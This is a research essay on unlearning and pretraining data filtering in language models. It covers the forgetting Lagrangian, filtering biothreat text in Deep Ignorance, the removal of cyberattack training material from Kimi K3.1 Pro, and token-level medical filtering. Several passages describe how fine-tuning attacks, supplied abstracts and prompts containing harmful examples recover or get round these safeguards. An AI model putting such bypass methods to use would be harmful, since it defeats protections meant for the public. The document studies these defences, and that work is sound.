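*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) defines removal for a network that has already trained on the unwanted examples. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, so training on the same data can produce many different sets of weights. A forgetting procedure succeeds if the probability distribution of the weights it produces, P, matches a reference distribution, Q, of weights that never depended on the unwanted examples.

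This definition doesn't require a model to forget anything the retained data already imply. Golatkar and colleagues point out that anyone can guess that a forgotten photograph of a face shows two eyes. In the toy corpus, a model trained on everything knows all 10,000 facts, and one retrained on the million retain-set documents knows about 6,300. Forgetting in this sense removes about 3,700 bits, but the model would have to lose all 10,000 to be ignorant of the facts.

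The forgetting procedure minimises what Golatkar and colleagues call the forgetting Lagrangian:

expected loss on the retained data + λ · D(P‖Q).

The weight λ sets the tradeoff between utility and forgetting, as α does in the face-recognition experiments. The divergence D, averaged over the possible sets of examples to forget, is an upper bound on the information that any analysis of the weights can give about an attribute of those examples. One way to reduce D is to add Gaussian noise to the weights, mostly in directions that barely change the loss on retained data.

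The researchers tested this method on a network that recognises ten celebrities:

| Examples to forget | Test error before | Test error after retraining without them | Test error after adding noise | Upper bound on remaining information, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 photographs of one person | 10.2% | 10.3% | 14.5% | 3,300 |
| Every photograph of one person | 10.2% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 13,200 |

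Retraining shows how much of the added error is due to the missing examples. A network that has never seen one of the ten people gets that person's test photographs wrong, which explains most of the increase in error from 10.2 to 18.4 percent. The noise adds another 2.6 points, which better engineering could in principle avoid. Forgetting only 100 photographs should barely raise the error, but the noise raises it by about 4 points.

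The upper bounds are too high to guarantee much. A yes-or-no attribute of the forgotten photographs contains at most 1 bit, so an attacker could still learn it with certainty under a limit of 3,300 nats. The amount of information that actually remains may be small, though. For a small logistic regression, where the researchers could estimate the distributions from 100 training runs, less than 1 nat remained.

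Golatkar and colleagues also warn that a bad forgetting method can make the forgotten examples more conspicuous. For instance, after training with random labels, a network's confidence on those examples was quite unlike that of a network that had never seen them. A similar problem can arise in the toy corpus, where a model ignorant of a fact loses 1 bit on it. If the model instead gives the true answer a probability of 10 percent, its loss rises to 3.32 bits, but anyone who reverses its answers will usually be right. A loss above 1 bit is therefore a sign of hidden knowledge or other damage.

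Being able to remove examples later can require a model to store more about its training data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget, and must come close to the result of retraining without those examples. The paper's simplest learner finds a threshold by returning the lowest number with a positive label. To forget that example, it would have to return the next-lowest number with a positive label, which the model never stored.

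Radić and colleagues construct datasets of n examples, with numbers between 1 and N, for which the ordinary threshold contains log₂(N/n) bits about the data. To support the exact deletion of up to m examples, where m is at most n/2, the model must hold at least m times as much information. With a million possible numbers, 1,000 examples and up to 100 deletions, this raises the requirement from 10 bits to almost 1,000. The bound is lower if forgetting only needs to be approximate. In another construction, ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear model, always outputs zero, so its output contains no information about the data. Supporting the exact deletion of even one example still requires about 0.2 bits per example in the dataset.

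Suppose a model has trained on the toy corpus's domain documents and a million retain-set documents, and its owner wants it to forget the domain documents without consulting any other data. To match a model retrained on the retain set alone, it should keep the 63 percent of domain facts that the retain set also mentions and lose the rest. The facts alone don't show which ones the retain set mentions, so the model would need about 9,500 extra bits to record this. The model doesn't need these bits if the owner still has the retained text or filters the corpus before training.

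### What the calculation leaves out

The toy model retains every mention and draws every possible inference, but real models have limited computation. They often don't learn a fact from a single mention, and Sobotka and colleagues' models lost the ability to generalise along the categories after the invented sentences stopped appearing. The 63 percent is therefore an upper limit on what remains after removal.

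Models also fail to combine facts they have. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that state three people's birth years and say that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model must then give a person's birth year immediately, without writing out the intermediate step. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, barely did better than random guessing among the three years. Most of that small advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. V-information, which includes only what a limited predictor can extract, would be lower than I(S;W) for such models. But a model that writes out its reasoning can take one step at a time, so a test that requires an immediate answer may overstate its ignorance.

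The calculation also treats a domain as a list of facts, but much of what people want to exclude is skill, such as planning an experiment or finding a flaw in a program, and a skill doesn't divide into independent yes-or-no answers. If a skill depends on practice that only the excluded texts provide, adjacent fields could lose more than their overlap in facts suggests. But a model may also develop the skill from practice in other domains, and then excluding those texts would do little to prevent it. Bits also don't measure danger, since one crucial step in a dangerous procedure may take only a few bits to state.

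Removing documents also removes everything else in them. A medical article contains ordinary biology, statistics and English, and a model that never reads it gets less training in all three. But leaving out a domain also frees training time and space in the weights for other material. This benefit doesn't appear in the toy corpus because its model has already learned everything else.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical 20 percent of a corpus and trained models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters for the same number of steps as on the full corpus, so the filtered models saw about 25 percent more of the other text. Their loss on general text was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than that of the unfiltered models. The toy corpus predicts an increase of at most 0.00001 bits on such text, which would be too small to see next to the gain from the extra text.

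Biology, the adjacent field, did worse. The table shows changes in the loss on correct answers to test questions, relative to the unfiltered models, as ranges over four model sizes. In the last row, Glarou and Jaggi also updated the model at regular intervals during training to raise its loss on some of the removed medical texts:

| Method | General questions | Biology | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
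| Removal | −0.10 to +0.03 | +0.30 to +0.49 | +1.24 to +1.39 |
| Removal and suppression | −0.05 to +0.17 | +0.59 to +1.01 | +3.94 to +4.79 |

As the toy corpus predicts, the loss is largest in the excluded domain, smaller in the adjacent field and almost zero elsewhere. The cause may be different, though. A filter that removes a fifth of a corpus takes out biology along with medicine, so the biology scores could fall because the model trains on less biology, even if no biology question depended on a medical fact. Glarou and Jaggi also suspect that, early in training, suppression damages features that medicine shares with other subjects, which could lower the scores too. One way to isolate the effect of shared facts would be to replace the removed articles with texts that teach the same biology without the medicine.

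## Leaving out biological-threat text and cyberattack text

In the toy corpus, removing a domain hides little if the remaining text supplies the same information. A real language model trained without text on biological threats scored no better than random guessing on one test of the subject. But a much larger model, whose later training left out cyberattack material, still solved 81 percent of the tasks on a hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version that kept the material.

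### Removing text about biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the rest on filtered versions of the same corpus. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web pages and then, in a final phase called annealing, on 50 billion tokens that mixed web pages with scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and question-and-answer text.

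The filter's first stage flags every document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list. To build the list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats, and 6,178 terms passed a second check. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the flagged documents and keeps those it rates harmless. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and deletes everything flagged, which was 8.42 percent of pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of annealing documents. The "weak" filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier in annealing, where it deleted 4.96 percent of documents.

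On a labelled test set, the keyword list found 98 percent of the threat-related documents, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were unrelated to threats. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. When the researchers deleted only the documents that the classifier rated more likely than not to be threat-related, they removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining corpus. By that standard, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter deleted were harmless, and many probably came from adjacent fields such as immunology.

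O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology, genetic techniques and bioweapons. The questions themselves are harmless, but the scores serve as a proxy for knowledge that could help an attacker. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other language models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also used a "cloze" version, in which the model never sees the four options together and the researchers compare the probability it gives to each answer, adjusted for length.

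The table shows accuracy in percent. Random guessing scores 25 on both biothreat tests. MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects, and the last three columns report results on tests of everyday reasoning and reading comprehension.

| Filter in pretraining, then annealing | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, cloze | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
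| List, list ("strong") | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| List, list and classifier ("weak") | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| List and classifier in both | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| List and classifier, list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

The models do better than chance when they can compare the options, although their cloze scores alone would suggest complete ignorance. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any of the four positions, Fano's inequality implies that the strongly filtered model has at least 0.04 bits of information about it per question, and the unfiltered model has at least 0.11 bits.

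Some of that information may come from skill at taking tests. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on false statements about biological threats, the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that biology-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. But unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, because extra practice on such questions raised the scores of both by about 2 points.

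Accuracy on the 405 dropped questions fell 24 points, from 73 percent for the unfiltered model to 49 percent for the strongly filtered one, compared with about 9 points on the other questions. This is probably because a model can often answer without seeing the question, by recognising which option is a true statement about biology. If so, dropping these questions discards some evidence of real knowledge along with the shortcuts.

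### The measured tax

O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of general ability. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weak filter by 0.1. The weak filter raised the average of the four general tests by 1.8 points, but nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 51.9 instead of 47.1, and using that score would remove most of the gain. A loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed among variations of this size.

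As in the toy corpus, a broad average can hide a loss in the adjacent field, which here is biology. Four of MMLU's 57 subjects are closely related to biology, so a 14-point loss on each would lower the average over subjects by only 1 point. The researchers report that filtering with the classifier didn't notably reduce scores on high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of this measure because both overlap with the biothreat test. That makes sense for checking whether a model retains ordinary biology, but the measured tax then omits losses in knowledge that a vaccine researcher would need.

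The design also doesn't measure the effect of having less data. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models made slightly more than one pass through their smaller corpora. If the deleted documents were of average length, the strongly filtered model repeated about 9 percent of what remained. In the annealing phase of the weak filter, the researchers filled the gap with documents that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The scores therefore show how much performance a model loses when other text replaces the deleted text, and the loss might be larger for a developer with no suitable replacement.

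### Missing facts and suppressed facts

A low score can mean that the weights lack the information or that the model fails to express it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity on harmful text. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did. But when they trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the biothreat scores of the circuit-broken models quickly recovered, while those of the filtered models didn't change. Such articles contain little about biological threats, so most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights.

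Fine-tuning on papers about biological threats is a harder test. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. In the toy corpus, 1,000 domain documents supplied 99 percent of the missing facts, but only because the model memorised every mention. The fine-tuning here made two passes through 24,453 papers, so real models seem to learn specialised facts much less efficiently than the toy model.

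This protection is limited, because 305 million tokens is less than 0.06 percent of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the texts to be harder to obtain than the computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could also use facts supplied in the prompt. The researchers generated 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biothreat papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both performed well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not reading comprehension, which models can learn from almost any text. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so a good score doesn't show that a model could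 plan an experiment or notice that one had gone wrong.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. The ability to use supplied facts can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could let only trusted users connect the model to a database of dual-use papers.

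Filtering seems less effective against behaviour that doesn't require precise facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models from another research group, one of which had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtered model resisted fine-tuning attacks only slightly better than the other, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. In the terms of the toy corpus, the retain set still contains plenty of information about toxicity.

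In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. This reduced the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third, and the model kept its useful abilities. By the same measure, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42 percent of the lead on the multiple-choice test and all of it on the cloze test. The choice of test can therefore affect the result more than the difference between the two experiments does.

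### Removing cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

To measure the effect of filtering, a developer needs a second model that differs only in its training data, and few developers publish results for one. For example, Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Fine-tuning on those genomes later improved some dual-use abilities. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering.

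The Chinese company Moonshot did make such a comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model of about 3 trillion parameters released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
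| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal caused the drop from 90.5 to 81 percent. The difference between K3 and K3.1 Pro has another cause. On its Kimi site, Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

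The removal also covered only part of the training. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) recounts Moonshot's explanation that hacking ability had risen steadily during post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the "mid-training" data, used between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. But K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so it inherited whatever K3 had already learned about cyberattacks. A model trained from scratch without the material might have scored lower.

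The uncut version gained 57 points over K3, and the released model gained 48, or about five-sixths as much. Most of the improvement therefore did not require security data. The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, because the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent.

The difference may also be partly chance. The smallest test that could produce all four scores in the table has 21 tasks, of which the models would have solved 7, 19, 17 and 18. On a test that small, the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score by two tasks, and two equally capable models could easily differ by as much. A test with 42 tasks would also fit the scores, and the drop would then be four tasks. The improvement over K3 is far too large to be due to chance.

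The released model does well on ordinary coding. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2 percent. On Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks, it scored 61.2 percent, up from 55.95 percent for its predecessor, K3. But none of these figures compares it with the uncut version. Extra post-training could have raised the scores by more than the removal lowered them, so how much the removal reduced coding ability remains unknown.

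### Overlap and other explanations

The two cases plausibly differ because cyberattack skills overlap more with the rest of the training text than biological-threat knowledge does. To exploit a software flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program uses memory, and write and debug a program of its own. General programming tasks train all of these abilities. But a model can hardly deduce from other text which mutations a laboratory observed in a particular influenza strain. Leaving out both domains should therefore remove most of the knowledge about such mutations but leave most of the ability to exploit software flaws.

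Kimi K3 is hard to explain this way, because it was good at coding but poor at developing exploits. American and British government evaluators tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a given vulnerability into a complete exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 percent, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On 41 tasks involving V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never ran code of its own choosing, while the most capable comparison models did so on an average of 20.

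The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that a lack of attack data held K3 back. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those outputs would cover programming well but include few attacks. If this conjecture is right, K3 was a kind of filtered model, and the filtering had a large effect.

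K3 may instead have had enough security knowledge but struggled with long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 strong on short, well-defined security problems, including memory corruption and browser exploitation, and particularly effective at adapting public exploit techniques to new settings. More reinforcement learning on long programming tasks could then have taught K3.1 Pro to use this knowledge, even without any security tasks. This would explain why the released model kept most of the improvement. It would also mean that removing material only after pretraining was too late, because the model had already learned the facts.

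The two experiments also used different kinds of test. WMDP-Bio tests recall of facts. In Moonshot's test, as Maier describes it, the model receives the program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of software such as the Linux kernel. Much of the information it needs is therefore in the prompt, as in the experiment with biothreat abstracts, where filtering also failed to prevent good scores. Moonshot's filtering might have had a much larger effect on a closed-book test of facts about known exploits, and O'Brien's filtering might have had a smaller effect on a practical test in biology.

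The filter's effectiveness may also depend on scale. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* trained on relatively little text and scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze test, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. Other open models of similar size score up to 25 points above chance. A larger corpus also contains more stray mentions that a filter misses. Experiments with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens therefore can't show how well the same filter would work for a model the size of Kimi.

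The filters also had different aims. O'Brien and colleagues chose to delete too much rather than too little. Moonshot wanted to keep general coding skills, and ordinary bug fixes can teach a model a lot about security flaws. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company's stated goal was to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability. A model that scores 81 percent can meet that goal if the best closed models score higher, as Moonshot says they do. The result therefore doesn't show how far a stricter filter could have lowered the score.

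A stricter filter would probably also reduce a model's usefulness more in cybersecurity than in biology, because attackers and defenders both need to find flaws in software. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own programs, including old ones that get little attention. A model that lacked the knowledge to attack those programs would be less useful for protecting them.

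Rathi and Radford suggest that developers of closed models could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users a fully capable one. They expect that a developer could train the filtered version further on the dual-use material fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find this expensive. The developer of an open model such as Kimi can't choose who does this further training.

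## Leaving out medicine, token by token

The biological-threat and cyberattack experiments compared an unfiltered model with only a few filtered ones. Rathi and Radford varied the amount of text they removed and the size of the models, so their results can be plotted as curves showing how much knowledge is lost in the excluded domain and in the field next to it. They also compared removing whole documents with removing single tokens, which are words or parts of words.

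Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Medicine was the forget set, biology was the adjacent set, and all other text was the retain set. Medicine stood in for a dangerous subject because models small enough for such a study learn too little about weapons for filtering to have a measurable effect. The definition of medicine includes symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology, but not psychiatry, public health or non-medical genetics.

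They then measured log-loss on medical papers from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and papers on other subjects from arXiv and PhilPapers. For the biology papers, they excluded medical words, such as the names of diseases, from the calculation, so a rise in biology loss means worse prediction of the remaining words.

### Labelling the tokens

Rathi and Radford found examples of medical tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. One language model described each feature in words, and another picked out the 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features responded to it far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above their averages). They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature,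 so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" can count as medical, not just "catheter".

This procedure needs a model with 9 billion parameters, which takes too much compute to run on an entire corpus. Rathi and Radford therefore used its labels to train a classifier that needs less compute, on 8.2 million tokens. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, because only the surrounding text shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. On web pages its F1 score was 0.89. This score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged tokens that are medical, and recall, the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags. A similar classifier for whole documents scored 0.94, so the document filter was not held back by a worse classifier.

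The filter then either leaves a flagged token in the text but masks the loss on it, or replaces the token with a placeholder. With masking, a model that reads "The stent arrived by courier on Monday" can still learn that a stent is a physical object. A placeholder prevents this, but the model then has to predict the rest of the sentence without that word.

### Why tokens beat documents

For models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford adjusted both filters to remove between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. Each setting gave one point on a plot of medical loss against biology loss. Filtering tokens gave a lower biology loss than filtering documents at the same medical loss, across the whole range.

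About 77 percent of documents contain medical tokens, and a document filter would have to delete them all to remove every medical token. Medical tokens make up no more than a tenth of the text in 40 percent of documents and more than a tenth in 37 percent. At its most accurate threshold, the document filter flagged 18 percent of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. It therefore deletes about one non-medical token for every medical one. It also leaves stray medical mentions in the other documents, and in the toy corpus such mentions were enough for a model to learn 63 percent of the facts.

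The gap between the two curves helps separate the unavoidable harm to other capabilities from the avoidable harm. If biology text depends on medical facts, a model that doesn't know those facts must do worse on biology, whichever filter produced it. When a document-filtered model and a token-filtered model have the same medical loss, the document-filtered model's extra biology loss therefore comes mostly from crude selection. This reasoning is only approximate, because the two models can lack different medical facts, and biology may need one set more than the other. The token filter also makes mistakes, so some of the token-filtered model's biology loss is avoidable too.

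Glarou and Jaggi built their own version of the token filter, which replaces medical tokens, and compared it with their document filter. The table shows the rise in loss on correct answers to test questions, in nats per token, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Parameters | Documents: medicine | Documents: biology | Ratio | Tokens: medicine | Tokens: biology | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
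| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.8 | 2.39 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 4.1 | 2.47 | 0.61 | 4.0 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 3.4 | 2.61 | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 2.9 | 3.04 | 1.01 | 3.0 |

The token filter did roughly twice as much damage as the document filter to both medicine and biology, so the ratio of medical to biology damage was about the same for both filters. This result alone doesn't confirm that token filtering is better. It doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford either, because a document filter strict enough to match the token filter's medical loss might have damaged biology more than the token filter did.

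The comparison also favours the document filter, because its models were trained on other text in place of the deleted text. The token filter hid 15 percent of tokens (20 percent for the largest model), and the model learned nothing from those positions. This probably explains part of the difference on general text, where loss rose by 0.02 to 0.06 nats with the token filter and fell slightly with the document filter.

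### Lost capability in units of compute

A rise in loss of half a nat is hard to interpret by itself. Rathi and Radford therefore ask how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their medical loss against their training compute, with both axes logarithmic.
2. Join the points with straight lines. This assumes that between neighbouring points, loss falls as a power of compute, L ∝ C^(−α).
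3. Measure the medical loss of a filtered model trained with compute C_f.
4. Find the compute C_b at which the unfiltered line reaches that loss. The slowdown is C_f/C_b. (The paper's appendix gives the fraction upside down.)

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold when the filter replaced medical tokens and about 30-fold when it removed documents. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so at 20 tokens per parameter it grows with the square of model size. Dividing 1.8 billion by the square root of the slowdown therefore gives the size of an unfiltered model that predicts medical text about as well as the filtered one. That size is about 22 million parameters for token filtering and about 330 million for document filtering.

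A model with 22 million parameters is smaller than any in the main series, which starts at 61 million. The figure of 7,000 therefore depends on the shape of the curve below that range, and we should read it as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The measure also makes differences look larger than they are in bits. If every tenfold increase in compute lowers an unfiltered model's medical loss by 10 percent, a 30-fold slowdown corresponds to a loss 17 percent higher, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to a loss 50 percent higher. The second slowdown is over 200 times the first, but the increase in loss is only about three times as large.

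*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) uses a similar measure, the fraction of a single unfiltered training run needed to reach the filtered model's loss. In one experiment, small models trained on simple children's stories that left out certain topics. On stories about deadlines, one of the missing topics, a filtered model did as well as the unfiltered model had 65 percent of the way through training, a slowdown factor of only 1.5. Stories about other topics evidently teach most of what a model needs to predict a story about a deadline, whereas ordinary web text teaches much less about medicine once the medical words are removed.

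### Exams and open questions

Loss on medical text is a favourable test for token filtering, because masking or replacing medical tokens during training directly affects a model's predictions of those tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models to answer multiple-choice questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, from the United States medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical subjects of MMLU. It slightly reduced scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities.

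The researchers then turned the models into chatbots and asked them common health questions, and another language model judged the answers. Token filtering made correct answers 10 to 20 times rarer (the paper's text and a figure caption give different numbers). One token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it discussed temperatures below freezing. The document-filtered model made the same mistake about colds, although its answers were better overall.

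The filtered models could still recognise medical text. A simple classifier using their internal activity distinguished medical tokens from others almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's. After the models were trained to refuse health questions and answer others, the model with replaced tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

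A filtered model can recognize medical text while knowing little medicine, because recognizing that a text is medical takes far fewer bits than knowing what it means. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtered models mainly learn to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Classifiers built on these models were worse than the baseline at telling neurology from infectious disease, which supports this explanation. A developer could therefore train a filtered model to refuse a whole missing domain, but would find it harder to train it to allow one part of the domain and refuse another.

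### What a rise in loss measures

When filtering raises the loss, part of the rise comes from missing facts. The rest can come from poor predictions of vocabulary and style, which a model can correct without learning any medicine. For example, a model that was never trained to predict "stent" may give it too low a probability even where a sensible reader who knew no medicine would guess it.

Results from Glarou and Jaggi suggest that this second part is large. They fine-tuned their filtered models on PubMed papers until the loss on such papers matched that of the unfiltered model, which had no extra training. This restored little of the missing medical knowledge. With 521 million parameters, the token-filtered model needed only 180,000 tokens to match, but its extra loss on medical questions fell only from 2.64 to 2.34 nats, so almost nine-tenths of the deficit remained. The document-filtered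 model needed 120,000 tokens, and its extra loss rose from 1.37 to 1.54 nats.

Rathi and Radford use the same criterion to measure resistance to fine-tuning. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring the medical loss took about nine times as many tokens after token replacement as after document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the ratio was 2.2. Both results favour the token filter, but they measure how quickly a model learns to predict medical papers. An attacker who needs correct answers may have to train for much longer.

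The two axes of Rathi and Radford's plot resemble the leakage and utility of the privacy funnel. A higher medical loss suggests less leakage, and a higher biology loss means less utility. The smallest possible increase in biology loss depends on the joint distribution of medical facts and all other text. Nobody knows that distribution for FineWeb-Edu or has computed the funnel for it. The measured curve shows what some filter achieved, so the lowest possible biology loss at each level of medical loss is on the curve or below it.

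Experiments by Rathi and Radford give direct evidence that some of the curves lie above the minimum. They compared classifiers of different quality, each set to remove exactly 20 percent of tokens, and the better classifiers gave a better tradeoff. The overlap between medicine and biology was the same every time, so the improvement came entirely from which tokens were removed. It is unknown whether the best classifier is close to the minimum.

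More biology text may also reduce some of the biology loss, as more text reduced the loss from removal in the toy corpus. That part of the loss would then come from a shortage of training data rather than from a conflict between knowing biology and not knowing medicine.

### The price of wrong labels

Even the best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11 percent of tokens in a balanced test. To simulate worse classifiers, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. Flipping 5 percent, for example, raises the error rate to 0.11 × 0.95 + 0.89 × 0.05, or 14.9 percent. The first few extra errors reduced the slowdown sharply, and further errors reduced it less and less.

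As in the toy corpus, a filter that misses only a small share of mentions can still let through at least one mention of most facts. Real classifiers tend to miss the same kinds of passage repeatedly, so their errors may expose fewer facts than the same number of random errors would, but with more mentions of each.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold and remove everything that might be medical. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough, because a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of the other text, from which a large model can still learn. Strict filtering also raised the loss on other subjects at every model size they tested. A filter that hides half the tokens doubles the text a developer must process to train on the same number of useful tokens.

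A token classifier can be trained without labels for single tokens. When Rathi and Radford used labels for whole sentences or documents instead, the filters were only slightly worse, though the gap grew with model size. Token classifiers could also improve on the labels of a weaker classifier, which document classifiers failed to do. These results matter for subjects without reliable autoencoder features.

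Filtering is much less effective when it starts late. Starting to mask medical tokens 40 percent of the way through training made the slowdown about ten times smaller. This supports the suspicion that Moonshot lost much of the possible benefit by removing cyberattack material only after pretraining.

### Whether the trend continues

Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering became more effective with scale, because unfiltered models improve at medicine faster than filtered ones as their size and training text grow. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, trained without texts on subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

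The pattern also appears in protein language models, which predict missing parts of amino-acid sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, trained with or without viral proteins. Over that range, the rank correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral proteins and by 0.071 for those trained without them. For non-viral proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

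That study also traces part of a tradeoff curve. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11 percent of the data) raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent of the data) raised it by 0.161 nats, so the smaller cut achieved almost two-thirds of the effect. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by less than 0.01 nats, so viral sequences evidently do little to help predict the others. Most of the increase in viral loss was in a single family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best.

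Part of the growth in the compute slowdown can occur even if filtering removes the same amount of knowledge at every scale. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, the document filter's effect on medical questions showed no upward trend between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters. A constant gap in nats between the filtered and unfiltered models' losses corresponds to a larger slowdown as the unfiltered model improves. If tenfold compute again lowers loss by 10 percent, a gap of 0.3 nats is an 8-fold slowdown when the unfiltered model's loss is 3.0 nats and a 21-fold slowdown when its loss is 2.0. A growing slowdown is therefore weak evidence that filtering removes more information from larger models.

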